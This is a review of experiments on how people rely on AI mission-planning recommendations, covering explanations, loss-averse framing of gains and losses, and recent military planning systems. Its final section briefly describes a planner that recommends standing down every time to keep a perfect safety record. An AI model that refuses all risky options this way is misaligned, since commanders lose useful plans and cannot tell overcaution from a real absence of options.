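| Recommendation | Response | Outcome | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Accepts | Correct acceptance | 60 | 36 |
| Right | Rejects | Wrong rejection | 0 | 24 |
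| Wrong | Rejects | Correct rejection | 40 | 16 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Wrong acceptance | 0 | 24 |

Both officers agree with the planner 60 percent of the time. But Officer A makes 100 correct decisions and Officer B makes 52, fewer than the 60 from accepting every recommendation.

An explanation can help people tell good recommendations from bad ones. It can also make them more or less willing to accept any recommendation. To distinguish these effects, researchers have to report how often people accept right recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones. In the robot delivery experiment, explanations led people to accept right recommendations more often and wrong ones less often, so they became better at telling the two apart.

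Most of these experiments offered only two options, so anyone who rejected bad advice was automatically right. With more than two plans to choose from, a commander can reject a bad one and still choose another bad one.

### Choosing between a first and a second plan

Several experiments asked people to direct a group of unmanned vehicles with help from a software agent. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports one in which the agent offered a top plan and a second plan for every mission. The top plan was wrong in three out of eight missions because of information from outside the software, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence, so a commander is best placed to catch this kind of mistake.

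Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. They performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable at the higher levels. Their workload and response times did not increase.

In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020), Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues used a similar task in which people defended a base. The simplest display showed the vehicles and proposed routes on a map. A second added the agent's reasoning, and a third also showed the uncertainties in the plans. People performed better with the fuller displays, and their trust matched the agent's reliability more closely. They did not report significantly more workload, but this time they responded more slowly.

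Telling people more about uncertainty does not necessarily make them more trusting. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that trust stopped rising when they added information about uncertainty to the interface. That could be a good result, since learning that a forecast is uncertain gives a person no reason to trust it more.

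In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested 131 students on 200 missions each. The software recommended Plan A, which was the right choice 75 percent of the time, and the student either accepted it or chose Plan B. To check the advice, students had to consider what each vehicle could do, how much each capability mattered and how the environment would affect it.

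For half of the missions, the display showed the importance the software assigned to each capability. For the other half, it also showed which environmental factors the software took into account and their predicted effects on both plans. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported less workload. That display is fairly close to showing a commander how two plans differ, although it contains much more than two values.

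In earlier experiments from the same laboratory, however, fuller explanations made people more accurate overall mainly because they accepted more of the right advice. They improved less at rejecting wrong advice and became more inclined to agree in general. Tatasciore and colleagues also describe a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which greater transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. They suggest that people do not always study the extra information closely enough to check the advice, in which case a detailed explanation may simply reassure them.

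About half of the 131 students also saw whether the software was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in each recommendation, but these labels didn't indicate what to check. They had no overall effect on accuracy. When confidence was lower, students took longer and rejected more of both the wrong and the right advice.

### A reason that reduced complacency

People who are doing several things at once may stop checking software that is usually right. Researchers call this complacency. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues measured it by counting how often people accepted wrong suggestions.

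In the first experiment, 60 people with an average age of 21 supervised a convoy of three vehicles in a simulated town while watching camera feeds for threats and answering questions from command. Software called RoboLeader suggested 18 detours to each person, 6 of them wrong. Messages from command contained everything participants needed to spot the wrong ones. For instance, command might report that a hazard on the original route had cleared.

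The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20. The first saw only the suggestion to change route. The second also saw a reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third saw both, along with how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information behind the reason.

A second experiment used another 60 people and gave them more to go on. The map now showed hazards on the detour as well as on the original route. When RoboLeader gave reasons, it listed the hazards on both routes and how much weight each one carried. The averages from the two experiments work out as follows:

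| Experiment and group | Right suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | Correct decisions out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, no reason | 93% | 54% | 14.1 |
| First, reason | 91% | 19% | 15.7 |
| First, reason and age of report | 94% | 44% | 14.7 |
| Second, no reason | 69% | 17% | 13.2 |
| Second, reasons | 68% | 15% | 13.3 |
| Second, reasons and age of report | 74% | 25% | 13.4 |

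In the first experiment, a short reason cut wrong acceptances by almost two thirds. It did not significantly increase wrong rejections, decision times or workload. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight were in the group that got no reasons.

The reason probably helped because it showed people which message to check. If RoboLeader recommended changing route to avoid a bomb and command had just reported the road clear, the contradiction was easy to see. Someone who saw only "change route" had to work out the reason for the change before they could disagree with it.

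### When more information made reliance worse

Adding the age of the report raised wrong acceptances from 19 to 44 percent, undoing much of this benefit. Wright and colleagues think the extra information was ambiguous. They had told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. A participant who could not decide whether a four-hour-old report still mattered may have left the judgement to RoboLeader.

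The same problem could affect a gain and loss summary. If the summary gives only the age of its data, such as "detection estimate four hours old," the commander still has to work out what that means for the decision. It might work better to state the consequence, such as "if the enemy has moved since the last report, the chance of detection could be 25 percent instead of 10." The experiment did not test this kind of wording.

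Trust ratings were a misleading guide to who relied on RoboLeader appropriately, and a designer who used them to choose an interface would have chosen the wrong one. The group that saw only RoboLeader's reasons made the best decisions but gave the lowest average rating, 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84. The group that saw no reasons averaged 58.6, and the group that saw both the reasons and the age of the report averaged 61.6. Only the difference between the two groups that saw reasons was statistically significant.

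In the second experiment, people accepted few wrong suggestions even when RoboLeader gave no reasons. Wright and colleagues take this as evidence that knowing more about the surroundings reduces complacency. But participants also rejected roughly three in ten of the right suggestions, compared with fewer than one in ten in the first experiment. Each group made fewer correct decisions than its counterpart in that experiment, and only slightly more than the 12 it would have made by accepting every suggestion. Participants also took longer, about 11 to 12.5 seconds per decision compared with about 8.

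The decisions may have been harder because both routes now had hazards. Some of the rejections may also have been disagreements about how much a hazard mattered, which would have been counted as mistakes. Either way, this experiment is closer to the situation of a commander who reads that a plan is safer but slower. RoboLeader's reasons made no significant difference to wrong acceptances or to the number of correct decisions, even though RoboLeader gave its weights.

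### Deciding whether to land a probe on Mars

In *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, Srivastava and Feigh (2024) asked 180 online participants to play a spacecraft commander in orbit around Mars. In each of ten trials, participants looked at six charts of a probe's planned descent, which showed factors such as heating and acceleration. They first decided whether to go ahead or abort, then saw an AI's recommendation and made a final decision. The AI was right in 60 percent of trials and failed in particular weather conditions.

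One group got no further help. Another saw a sentence explaining which charts had led to each verdict. A third began each trial with information about the weather, navigation and the probe's angle of entry. The fourth got both kinds of help.

People without help made the correct final decision about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 80 percent for people with help. Overall agreement with the AI did not change significantly, so measuring only agreement would have missed the improvement. With help, agreement with the AI's wrong verdicts fell towards 40 percent. If it was exactly 40 percent, the 80 percent success rate implies that people accepted about 93 percent of the right verdicts.

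Explanations and background information improved decisions by similar amounts. People who got only the explanation changed their minds to match the AI slightly more often, while those who saw the background information were better at noticing when the AI was wrong. Both kinds of help made the task more mentally demanding.

The design made mistakes easier to catch than they would be in practice. When the AI was wrong, its explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted its verdict, so a careful reader could find signs of the error. The groups with background information also saw the AI's assessment of whether conditions were safe, which was always correct. If a mission planner's model of the situation wrongly had the enemy watching the ridge road, its explanation for avoiding the road would still be coherent.

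The comparison between groups also has a weakness because Srivastava and Feigh did not randomly assign people across all four. They reused data from earlier experiments for the group without help and the group with background information alone.

### Pilots who started from the recommendation

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, studied 32 professional airline pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot faced three situations that required a diversion to another airport. All of them had a table with the weather, runways, flying time and remaining fuel for nearby airports. The researchers gave eight pilots each of the following versions:

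- **Table only:** The software gave no advice.
- **Recommendations:** In an emergency, the software recommended up to three airports and marked problems at each airport in yellow or red.
- **Continuous support:** The software marked possible problems throughout the flight but never recommended an airport.
- **Both:** The software marked problems during normal flight and made recommendations in an emergency.

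In the third situation, Hamburg airport closed about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it had no information about traffic. Other flights bound for Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, which was running out of room. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as relying too much on the software if the pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic. This is a sensible measure for decisions that often have no single right answer.

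| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and the table alone was statistically significant (*p* = .02). With eight pilots per group, the order of the two middle versions could easily be due to chance.

The pilots' spoken reasoning suggests why recommendations had this effect. When an engine failed in the first situation, all eight pilots in the recommendation group began with the airports the software recommended. Those with continuous support more often came up with their own options. Zhang and colleagues call the first approach backward reasoning, because the pilot starts from an answer and looks for objections to it. In forward reasoning, the pilot starts from the situation and works towards an answer. Two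 pilots in the recommendation group did think of the traffic at Hanover, and both had ignored the recommendations and considered their options independently.

A recommendation can also match what people would have done anyway. In the second situation, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The software recommended Casablanca, although four pilots the researchers consulted beforehand had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. In the simulator, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the table. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, and most of those who would otherwise have preferred Faro chose it for that reason. The 100 percent agreement rate in the recommendation group is therefore almost no evidence of how much the software influenced the pilots.

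Recommendations alone did not make pilots significantly faster than continuous support in any of the three situations. Combining the two seemed to help most in the heart attack situation. Pilots with both decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for this is weak (*p* = .073). Many pilots with both had already settled on Casablanca in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. This preparation was less useful at Hamburg, because pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency in which they had to land quickly.

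A gain and loss summary would probably affect commanders differently depending on whether they have studied the map. Those who have can compare the summary with a view they already hold, while those who have not may come to see the whole problem as a choice between 30 percentage points of detection and 40 minutes.

Some pilots suggested that the software hide its recommendation until they had made their own choice. One compared this to good cockpit practice, where a captain who wants the first officer's honest opinion avoids giving their own first.

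Seventeen of the pilots asked what the software's figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach to the airport, while only three asked why it had made a particular recommendation. A commander who reads "40 minutes longer" might similarly want to know whether that includes loading the vehicle.

### Why explanations help in some experiments and not others

Research on AI advice outside the military has found less benefit from explanations. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues review, explanations often led people, including experts, to trust the advice blindly. One of these studies, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, found that explanations can reduce overreliance under certain conditions, but those conditions may be uncommon in real work. Asking people to decide before they see the advice reduces overreliance more reliably, although they tend to dislike it. The Mars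 participants decided first but still ended up agreeing with many of the wrong verdicts.

Experiments from 2026 do not settle the question. *Agentic Path Maps* does not show whether people could tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the four ship's officers judged manoeuvres that had no agreed right answer.

Much of the disagreement between studies is probably due to whether people could check the explanation. In the convoy experiment, messages from command could contradict RoboLeader's reason. In the robot delivery experiment, participants had a price list and could work out which route was cheaper. Nothing on the pilots' screens could have shown them the traffic at Hanover, so they had to think of it themselves.

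How often the advice is wrong also matters. In the experiments with vehicles and the Mars probe, the software was wrong in a quarter to two fifths of cases, so people had good reason to stay alert. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Gegoff and colleagues in which participants knew how reliable the software was. Fuller explanations helped them reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Armed forces would presumably want a planner that is right much more often than RoboLeader, so fuller explanations may not help commanders reject its wrong advice.

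A lower error rate also changes how useful an explanation is, even if people behave the same way. Suppose RoboLeader were wrong only 5 times in 100, and people accepted right and wrong suggestions at the rates in the first convoy experiment. They would make about 90 correct decisions with or without a reason. The reason would prevent nearly two wrong acceptances but cause about two more wrong rejections. The increase in wrong rejections was small enough to be chance, so this estimate may be too pessimistic. Whether the explanation was worthwhile would then depend mostly on how much harm each kind of mistake does. It would clearly be worthwhile if a wrong acceptance leads to an ambush and a wrong rejection causes a ten-minute delay.

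Experts know more facts that they can use to challenge a planner, but they still have to think of them. Five of the eight pilots who had only the table gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations. All of them were professionals, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. The students in the convoy experiment had less knowledge of their own to draw on, but command's messages gave them the relevant facts.

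### Whether a stated loss would prompt people to object

None of these experiments compared a recommendation that stated its largest loss with one that did not, but the results suggest that a stated loss would help when the commander has something to judge it against. A commander with a deadline can check "40 minutes longer" against it, much as the convoy participants could check RoboLeader's reason against command's messages. The students who judged travel plans also used stated trade-offs well, but they had a description of what the traveller cared about.

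If the commander has no relevant fact or clear priority, a stated loss might work more like the low-confidence label and make people warier of good and bad plans alike. It would be even less informative than the label in one respect, because every recommendation that involves a real trade-off has a loss, whether the recommendation is right or wrong. The commander therefore can't tell whether to object from the presence of a loss, and its size helps only if the commander knows how much is too much. If people also react more strongly to losses than to equal gains (loss aversion), they may reject some good plans.

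The pilots' reactions to the red markings show that a stated drawback can influence people who consider it harmless. In the Hamburg situation, the runways at Berlin and some other airports were slightly wet, and the software marked this in red. Pilots who had only the table dismissed the wet runways as not critical or did not mention them. Many of those who saw the markings also thought the runways were safe, but found the colour hard to ignore. One said, "That's why I looked a bit at Hanover."

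In this case the drawbacks belonged to the alternatives, so they pushed pilots towards the airport the software recommended. A gain and loss summary can do the same, since "30 percentage points less likely to be detected" also describes a drawback of the ridge road. The markings also drew pilots' attention to the runways when the real problem was traffic, which the software did not measure.

A warning about what the planner leaves out might address this, but it may need to be specific. Zhang and colleagues told their pilots that the AI did not consider anything missing from the table, but six of the eight who received recommendations still chose Hanover without considering traffic. Participants in the Air Force experiment knew exactly which criterion one agent ignored and seem to have compensated for it. For the valley track, a specific warning after the gain and loss would be "this comparison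 does not consider the village on the route." This only works for omissions that the planner's designers or the commander's staff already know about.

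## How people weigh a stated gain against a stated loss

People often give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. A recommendation can therefore look like a bad trade even when its stated gain is larger than its stated loss. The baseline plan determines which difference counts as the loss. Most of the evidence comes from people choosing between gambles for money. A few experiments used military tasks or military staff, with mixed results, and none measured how people weigh the gain and loss in a planner's recommendation.

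### Reference points and the value function

The best-known account of this behaviour is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. Kahneman and Tversky (1984) illustrate its starting point with a $20 bet on a coin toss. People usually think of small outcomes like these as gains or losses from a neutral reference point, such as the status quo. Kahneman and Tversky thought it unrealistic that a person would instead compare their current wealth with that wealth plus or minus $20.

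Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated how strongly people feel a gain or loss of size *x*:

value of a gain = *x*^0.88

value of a loss = −2.25 × *x*^0.88

The exponent is below 1 because each extra unit matters slightly less than the one before, so doubling a gain makes it feel about 1.84 times as large. The multiplier of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size.

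These figures are medians from 25 graduate students, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat fee. On a typical trial, a student saw a gamble, such as a 25 percent chance of $150 and a 75 percent chance of $50, and chose between it and each of seven certain amounts. In other questions, students said how large a prize would make a coin toss acceptable. When the possible loss was $100, the median answer was $202.

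In the earlier worked example, plan R was 25 percentage points less likely to be detected than plan A but 10 minutes slower. Scaling these differences by the usual ranges gives a gain of 0.45 and a loss of 0.33. The formula turns them into felt values of about 0.50 and −0.86, so R looks worse than A even though its scaled gain is larger than its scaled loss.

At these estimates, a gain has to be about 2.5 times as large as a loss to make up for it. To make up for those ten minutes, R would need to be 46 percentage points less likely to be detected than A. A's chance of detection is only 45 percent, so even a plan that the enemy could never detect would look slightly worse than A.

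This calculation is only an illustration, because the estimates come from gambles with money and people may weigh minutes differently. Loss aversion could also lead a reader to the correct choice by accident, since A is the better plan if all four criteria matter equally.

### How the baseline changes the wording

The planner can describe the same two plans in opposite ways:

| Wording | Felt gain | Felt loss | Plan that looks better |
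|---|---|---|---|
| "Compared with A, R is 25 points less likely to be detected and 10 minutes slower." | 0.50 | 0.86 | A |
| "Compared with R, A is 10 minutes faster and 25 points more likely to be detected." | 0.38 | 1.12 | R |

With the 1992 estimates, whichever plan is the baseline looks better whenever neither scaled difference is more than about 2.5 times the other.

A gain and loss summary normally uses the alternative as the baseline, so loss aversion should count against the recommendation. The robot that Sukkerd and colleagues tested instead describes what an alternative would improve and worsen. This makes the robot's own route the baseline, so loss aversion should favour that route. A designer could therefore make people more or less willing to accept a recommendation by changing the baseline, without changing any of the figures.

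The commander may also have a different reference point, such as a plan already under way or a goal. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, a study of tactical planning, extends prospect theory to consider where outcomes lie relative to goals. It concludes that planning aids need to account for those goals.

Tversky and Kahneman found that the reference point can strongly affect how people weigh gains against losses. They asked students what prize would make a coin toss that risked losing $50 as attractive as one that would either lose $20 or win $50. The median answer was $112, or about $2 of extra prize for each extra dollar at risk. When a second version added $70 to each of the three fixed amounts, so that no outcome was a loss, students wanted only about $1 more for each dollar they gave up. In another pair of questions, removing the losses lowered the figure from about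 $2 to $1.35.

A deadline might work similarly. If both plans finish well before it, a commander may see "10 minutes slower" as a smaller safety margin instead of a loss. If A meets the deadline and R misses it, the same 10 minutes should count for much more.

### Framing the same outcome as a success or a failure

Framing means describing the same facts in different ways, for example as a chance of success or a chance of failure. Prospect theory predicts that this can change people's choices, partly because they do not treat probabilities at face value. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a probability *p* of a loss has this weight in a decision:

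*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 ÷ (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For gains, the exponent is 0.61. An even chance then has a weight of 0.45 for losses and 0.42 for gains.

Suppose a convoy has ten trucks. Plan X will certainly lose two of them. Plan Y has an even chance of losing four or none, so both plans deliver eight trucks on average. The 1992 estimates predict the following choices:

| Description | Felt value of X | Felt value of Y | Predicted choice |
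|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks lost | −4.14 | −3.46 | Y |
| Trucks that arrive | 6.23 | 5.99 | X |

People tend to gamble to avoid a certain loss when their options are described in terms of losses, but they tend to prefer the certain result when the options are described in terms of successes.

The same weights affect how people react to a chance of detection. Cutting it from 45 to 20 percent would feel like a reduction of about 17 points, but cutting it from 25 percent to zero would feel like about 29. The phrase "25 points less likely to be detected" describes both cases, so a commander needs to see each plan's chance of detection as well as the difference.

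*Systematic analysis of framing bias in missile defense* (2007) tested framing in three versions of the same mathematical problem. In a simple lottery, people avoided risk when the wording was positive and took risks when it was negative, as prospect theory predicts. When they ranked options on several criteria, they performed significantly better with positive wording. Framing had a weaker effect when they allocated missile defences in a simulation. The paper concludes that biases in a simple choice do not necessarily carry over to a complex one, where the design of the graphical interface matters more than the framing.

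Studying several plans on a map is probably closer to the simulation. But a two-value summary simplifies the problem and makes it more like the lottery, especially for a commander who reads nothing else. Shortening the explanation could therefore make its wording more influential, though nobody appears to have tested this.

### Advice to present outcomes as mission success

In their 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen and colleagues recommend that military interfaces present outcomes as mission success instead of possible mission failure. They give several reasons:

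- People who think in terms of losses take more risks, and may accept the chance of a severe loss later to avoid a certain loss now.
- Loss aversion affects decisions that involve no risk as well as risky ones.
- Recordings from the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion, suggest that people react emotionally to losses.
- There is some evidence that people process information about losses less effectively.

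They also report that graphic displays of uncertainty made decisions more accurate in several experiments but did not reduce loss aversion. These results suggest that a designer can't rely on a better chart to reduce it.

The advice to describe only successes works well for probabilities, because each one has an equivalent positive form. An interface can replace "a 45 percent chance of detection" with "a 55 percent chance of escaping detection" without losing information. Ten extra minutes have no such equivalent, so a planner that described only successes would have to leave them out.

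Leaving out the loss would be a serious omission, because a commander can't reject a loss they never see. Suppose the reconnaissance team has to finish within 25 minutes to meet a helicopter. Plan R takes 30 minutes and plan A takes 20. A commander who reads only that R is less likely to be detected could easily approve it and strand the team. The ship's officers who saw only each manoeuvre's gain doubted whether they knew enough to decide.

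Describing plans by their successes also tends to bias people towards a guaranteed result. If the convoy's mission needs at least nine trucks, only plan Y can succeed, but describing the plans by how many trucks arrive would make plan X look better.

A planner can follow the advice by using positive wording for probabilities and still state what its plan gives up.

### How large and how general loss aversion is

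The 1992 multiplier is probably somewhat too high. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles in economics, psychology, neuroscience and other fields. The average multiplier was 1.955, with a 95 percent probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) compares this result with two earlier meta-analyses. Neumann and Böckenholt examined 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands and estimated a multiplier of 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the statistical model. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart examined 17 studies of gambles and estimated 1.31. The brand studies may be the most relevant to mission planning because products, like plans, differ in several ways at once.

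The choice of estimate makes a large difference to the example. If the exponent stays at 0.88, R's gain always feels like 0.50, but the loss varies:

| Source of the multiplier | Multiplier | Felt loss of 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | 2.25 | 0.86 |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.955 | 0.74 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, higher estimate | 1.73 | 0.66 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt, lower estimate | 1.49 | 0.57 |
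| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 1.31 | 0.50 |
| No loss aversion | 1 | 0.38 |

R looks worse than A at most of these estimates and equal to it at the lowest. The exponent matters less here, and there is good evidence that it should be below 1. *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) analysed 812 estimates from 166 papers and found that people, on average, become less sensitive as amounts grow.

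People also differ widely from the average multiplier. In three representative surveys of about 3,000 Americans in total, around half were willing to accept gambles that included a possible loss and would lose them money on average. Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of students, had suggested that 70 to 90 percent of people are loss averse. A correction for the average commander, such as shrinking every stated loss, would therefore mislead many commanders.

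Loss aversion also depends on the circumstances. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, identify six conditions that make loss-averse choices more likely, including describing the safe option as the status quo and stating the amounts in large numbers. In other experiments, loss aversion appeared when possible gains ran up to $40 and losses only to $20, but disappeared when both had the same range. A commander who has seen many recommendations with large gains and small losses might therefore find an ordinary loss unusually large.

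*Measurement-induced focusing and the magnitude of loss aversion* (Harinck, Van Beest and colleagues, 2012) found in three studies that the size of loss aversion depended on whether people compared gains with losses or losses with gains. A commander might therefore answer "is the lower risk worth ten minutes?" differently from "are ten minutes too much to give up for the lower risk?"

Some critics doubt that loss aversion explains the classic results. In a well-known experiment, people given a mug wanted more money to sell it than other people would pay for one. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), David Gal, then a Stanford graduate student, repeated this experiment in 2003 and got the usual result, but was not convinced by the usual explanation. People might also keep a mug out of inertia, because they see no strong reason to trade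 it. If inertia is the main cause, a commander would tend to stay with a plan the staff had already started preparing, however the planner worded the differences.

### Evidence from military officers

*When Do Their Casualties Count?* (Roblyer, 2009) reports two experiments in which military officers and defence civilians decided whether to attack a target when the attack was likely to harm civilians. Some participants learned that their side was winning the war and others that it was losing.

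Participants were generally more willing to attack when the target was valuable and the expected civilian casualties were low. Whether their side was winning or losing affected their decisions only when both the target's value and the expected casualties were high. In those cases, people on the losing side were more likely to support the attack and less sensitive to civilian harm. Roblyer also analysed six years of Israeli attacks during the second Intifada and found the same effect of winning or losing across the whole period.

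These experiments varied the military situation, not the wording of a recommendation, but they suggest that an officer's reference point comes partly from how the war is going, which a planner's designer can't control. They also suggest that reference points matter most in close decisions, when a commander most needs a fair statement of the trade-off.

Gray (2023) tested presentation more directly, using prototype dashboards that tracked training tasks for Air Force leaders and their subordinates. The gain and loss versions differed in their use of red and green and in whether they emphasised completed or remaining tasks. Gray expected leaders to perform better with the loss version and subordinates with the gain version. The results did not fully support this prediction and differed from earlier findings on prospect theory. Gray suggests that people may not value training tasks the way they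 value money. The same may be true of minutes and detection risk.

### Wordings that could reduce the distortion

Designers could change a gain and loss summary in several ways to make the baseline less important. None of these changes has had a direct test in a planner's gain and loss summary, although related experiments give some guidance:

| Approach | Example | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Use both baselines | "R is 25 points less likely to be detected than A. A is 10 minutes faster than R." | None |
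| Give both plans' own figures | "R takes 30 minutes, with a 20 percent chance of detection. A takes 20 minutes, with a 45 percent chance." | The Air Force experiments displayed several plans' figures, but did not compare them with gain and loss wording |
| Use positive wording for probabilities | "R has an 80 percent chance of escaping detection. A has a 55 percent chance." | Positive wording helped people rank missile defence options, but framing had less effect in the simulation |
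| Compare each plan with the goal | "R finishes 15 minutes before the deadline. A finishes 25 minutes before it." | Money gambles only |
| Give gains and losses equal visual emphasis | The same size and colour for both | Gray's dashboards varied colour and emphasis together, with mixed results |

Using both baselines is promising because it presents each difference as an advantage. With the 1992 estimates, R's advantage feels like 0.50 and A's like 0.38, so R looks better. If the planner described both differences as drawbacks, R's would feel like 0.86 and A's like 1.12, so R would still look better, and the choice would no longer depend on the wording.

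Natural units are easier to judge than scaled scores, but the size of the unit may matter too. Large numbers are one of Ert and Erev's conditions for loss aversion, so "600 seconds slower" might put people off more than "10 minutes slower".

Charts should also give the gain and the loss equal emphasis. A bar that shows only the people harmed tends to cause more fear and worry than one that also shows everyone else who was at risk, so a chart of detection risk could show the chance of escaping detection alongside the chance of detection. Printing only the loss in red would probably give it too much weight, given how the airline pilots reacted to red markings.

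## What recent military planning systems report with a plan

The military planning systems described in 2025 and 2026 calculate most of the figures needed to summarize a plan's largest gain and largest loss, but none appears to give the commander such a summary. Some of the systems are only designs. Researchers tested others in simulators, and the one study with human users recruited people with no military experience. The simulations still revealed two problems that better wording can't solve. A planner can break a safety limit even when its average figures appear to be within that limit, and changing the simulated enemy can reverse which of two plans looks better.

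### Two designs that nobody has built

In April 2026, Park and colleagues proposed an architecture for comparing military plans, but they have not tested it. Software would play each friendly plan against the enemy plan it rates most likely, then compare the friendly plans by probability of success, estimated damage and reliability. The interface would show how the software reached each forecast, the phases in which a plan's advantages and disadvantages arise, and what the staff might need to adjust.

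Knowing the phase could change a decision. On the ammunition run, most of the ridge road's 40 percent chance of detection might come from one bare stretch near the end. A commander who knew that could cover the stretch with smoke instead of sending the vehicle through the valley. "Reliability" would be harder to use without a definition, because it could mean either that the plan rarely fails or that the forecast rests on good intelligence.

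The system's explanations could be misleading because, in the final architecture, the software selects the plan with the highest likelihood of success and only then assesses that plan's strengths and weaknesses. Low damage could therefore be listed as a strength of the recommended plan even though it did not influence the recommendation.

The design does show uncertainty about the enemy. Its map uses solid lines for units that sensors have located and dashed lines for units that the software infers from doctrine and terrain. A gain and loss summary could similarly mark any figure that depends mostly on inferred units.

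*A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (Braga, Barbieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the Brazilian Navy, Army and Air Force that also has no prototype. Agents built on language models would search intelligence, weather, logistics and sensor data and suggest options. For a supply route, they would list the advantages and risks of each alternative. Every recommendation would include a justification that the commander could trace back to the data, and a human would have to approve any action that affects weapons.

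Braga and colleagues would evaluate a future prototype by measuring the share of recommendations that arrive with a complete chain of evidence, how often people override the software, and how long approval takes. A chain of evidence would help a commander notice that a detection estimate relies on an old patrol report. But counting the recommendations that have one would only show that the software had attached its sources, which could include a weather report that had no effect on the route it chose.

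### A single score from a simulator

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, built a working system. Its language-model agents write plans for bombers and fighters to attack a defended command centre. A simulator then runs each plan many times against an opponent that predicts where the aircraft will go, and a report ranks the plans by a score:

score = *λ*₁ × success rate − *λ*₂ × cost − *λ*₃ × deviation from the planned path

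Cost combines aircraft losses and ammunition, and each *λ* is a weight. Because the score is a weighted sum, the software could easily calculate where the top plan most beats the runner-up and where it falls furthest behind. A commander can't tell from the score alone whether the top plan succeeds more often or just loses fewer aircraft. Huang and colleagues suggest that their report could help commanders choose, but no commander took part in the tests.

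### An average that hides a dangerous mission

Some requirements cannot be traded off against other goals. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues, November 2026) presents CONCORD, a framework for planning air strikes under three limits. At least 90 percent of the crewed aircraft must survive, every survivor must return with at least 15 percent of its fuel, and no crewed aircraft may enter closed airspace. Each mission has four or six crewed aircraft, so losing one breaks the first limit. The planner chooses the routes, weapons and timing, and it can recommend standing down. The researchers tested it in a wargame simulator, without planning staff.

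They explain the central problem with a small example. A planner faces two equally likely contexts and has three options in each:

| Option | Reward | Missions that break a limit in context A | Missions that break a limit in context B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky plan | 1.0 | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious plan | 0.8 | 0% | 10% |
| Defer the decision | 0.3 | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the commander allows no more than 5 percent of missions to break a limit. If this applies to the average across both contexts, the planner chooses the cautious plan in both, with an average violation rate of (0 + 10)/2 = 5 percent and an average reward of 0.8. But every violation happens in context B, at twice the permitted rate. If the 5 percent applies to each context separately, the planner has to defer in context B, and the average reward drops to 0.55.

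If a commander in context B reads "breaks a limit in 5 percent of missions," the figure is a correct average, but the crews' risk there is twice as high.

This also happened in the simulator. Bagci and colleagues tested each trained planner on 200 missions in each of five scenarios. Two planners broke a limit in 3.4 and 3.9 percent of their missions overall, within the 5 percent allowed. All of each planner's violations came from one scenario, where the rates were 17.0 and 19.5 percent. The researchers conclude that a planning tool should report the violation rate for each scenario.

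### Why a 5 percent limit needs 59 clean trials

A planner has to estimate violation rates from simulated missions. If a plan breaks a limit exactly 5 percent of the time, the probability of *n* missions in a row without a violation is 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1 percent for 58 missions and 4.8 percent for 59. The planner therefore needs 59 missions in a row without a violation to support, with 95 percent confidence, the claim that the violation rate is no higher than 5 percent.

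A small number of simulated missions without a violation is more reassuring than it should be. A plan that breaks a limit 5 percent of the time would still produce 20 clean missions in a row about 36 percent of the time. A single violation raises the total number of missions needed to support the claim to 93. An interface that reports "no violations" should therefore also show how many missions the planner simulated.

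### "No acceptable plan exists" and "no plan has yet been certified"

A planner that rejects every risky option may never accumulate 59 failure-free trials of any option. It would then recommend standing down every time and have a perfect safety record. No one could tell from that record whether no acceptable plan existed or the planner had failed to find one.

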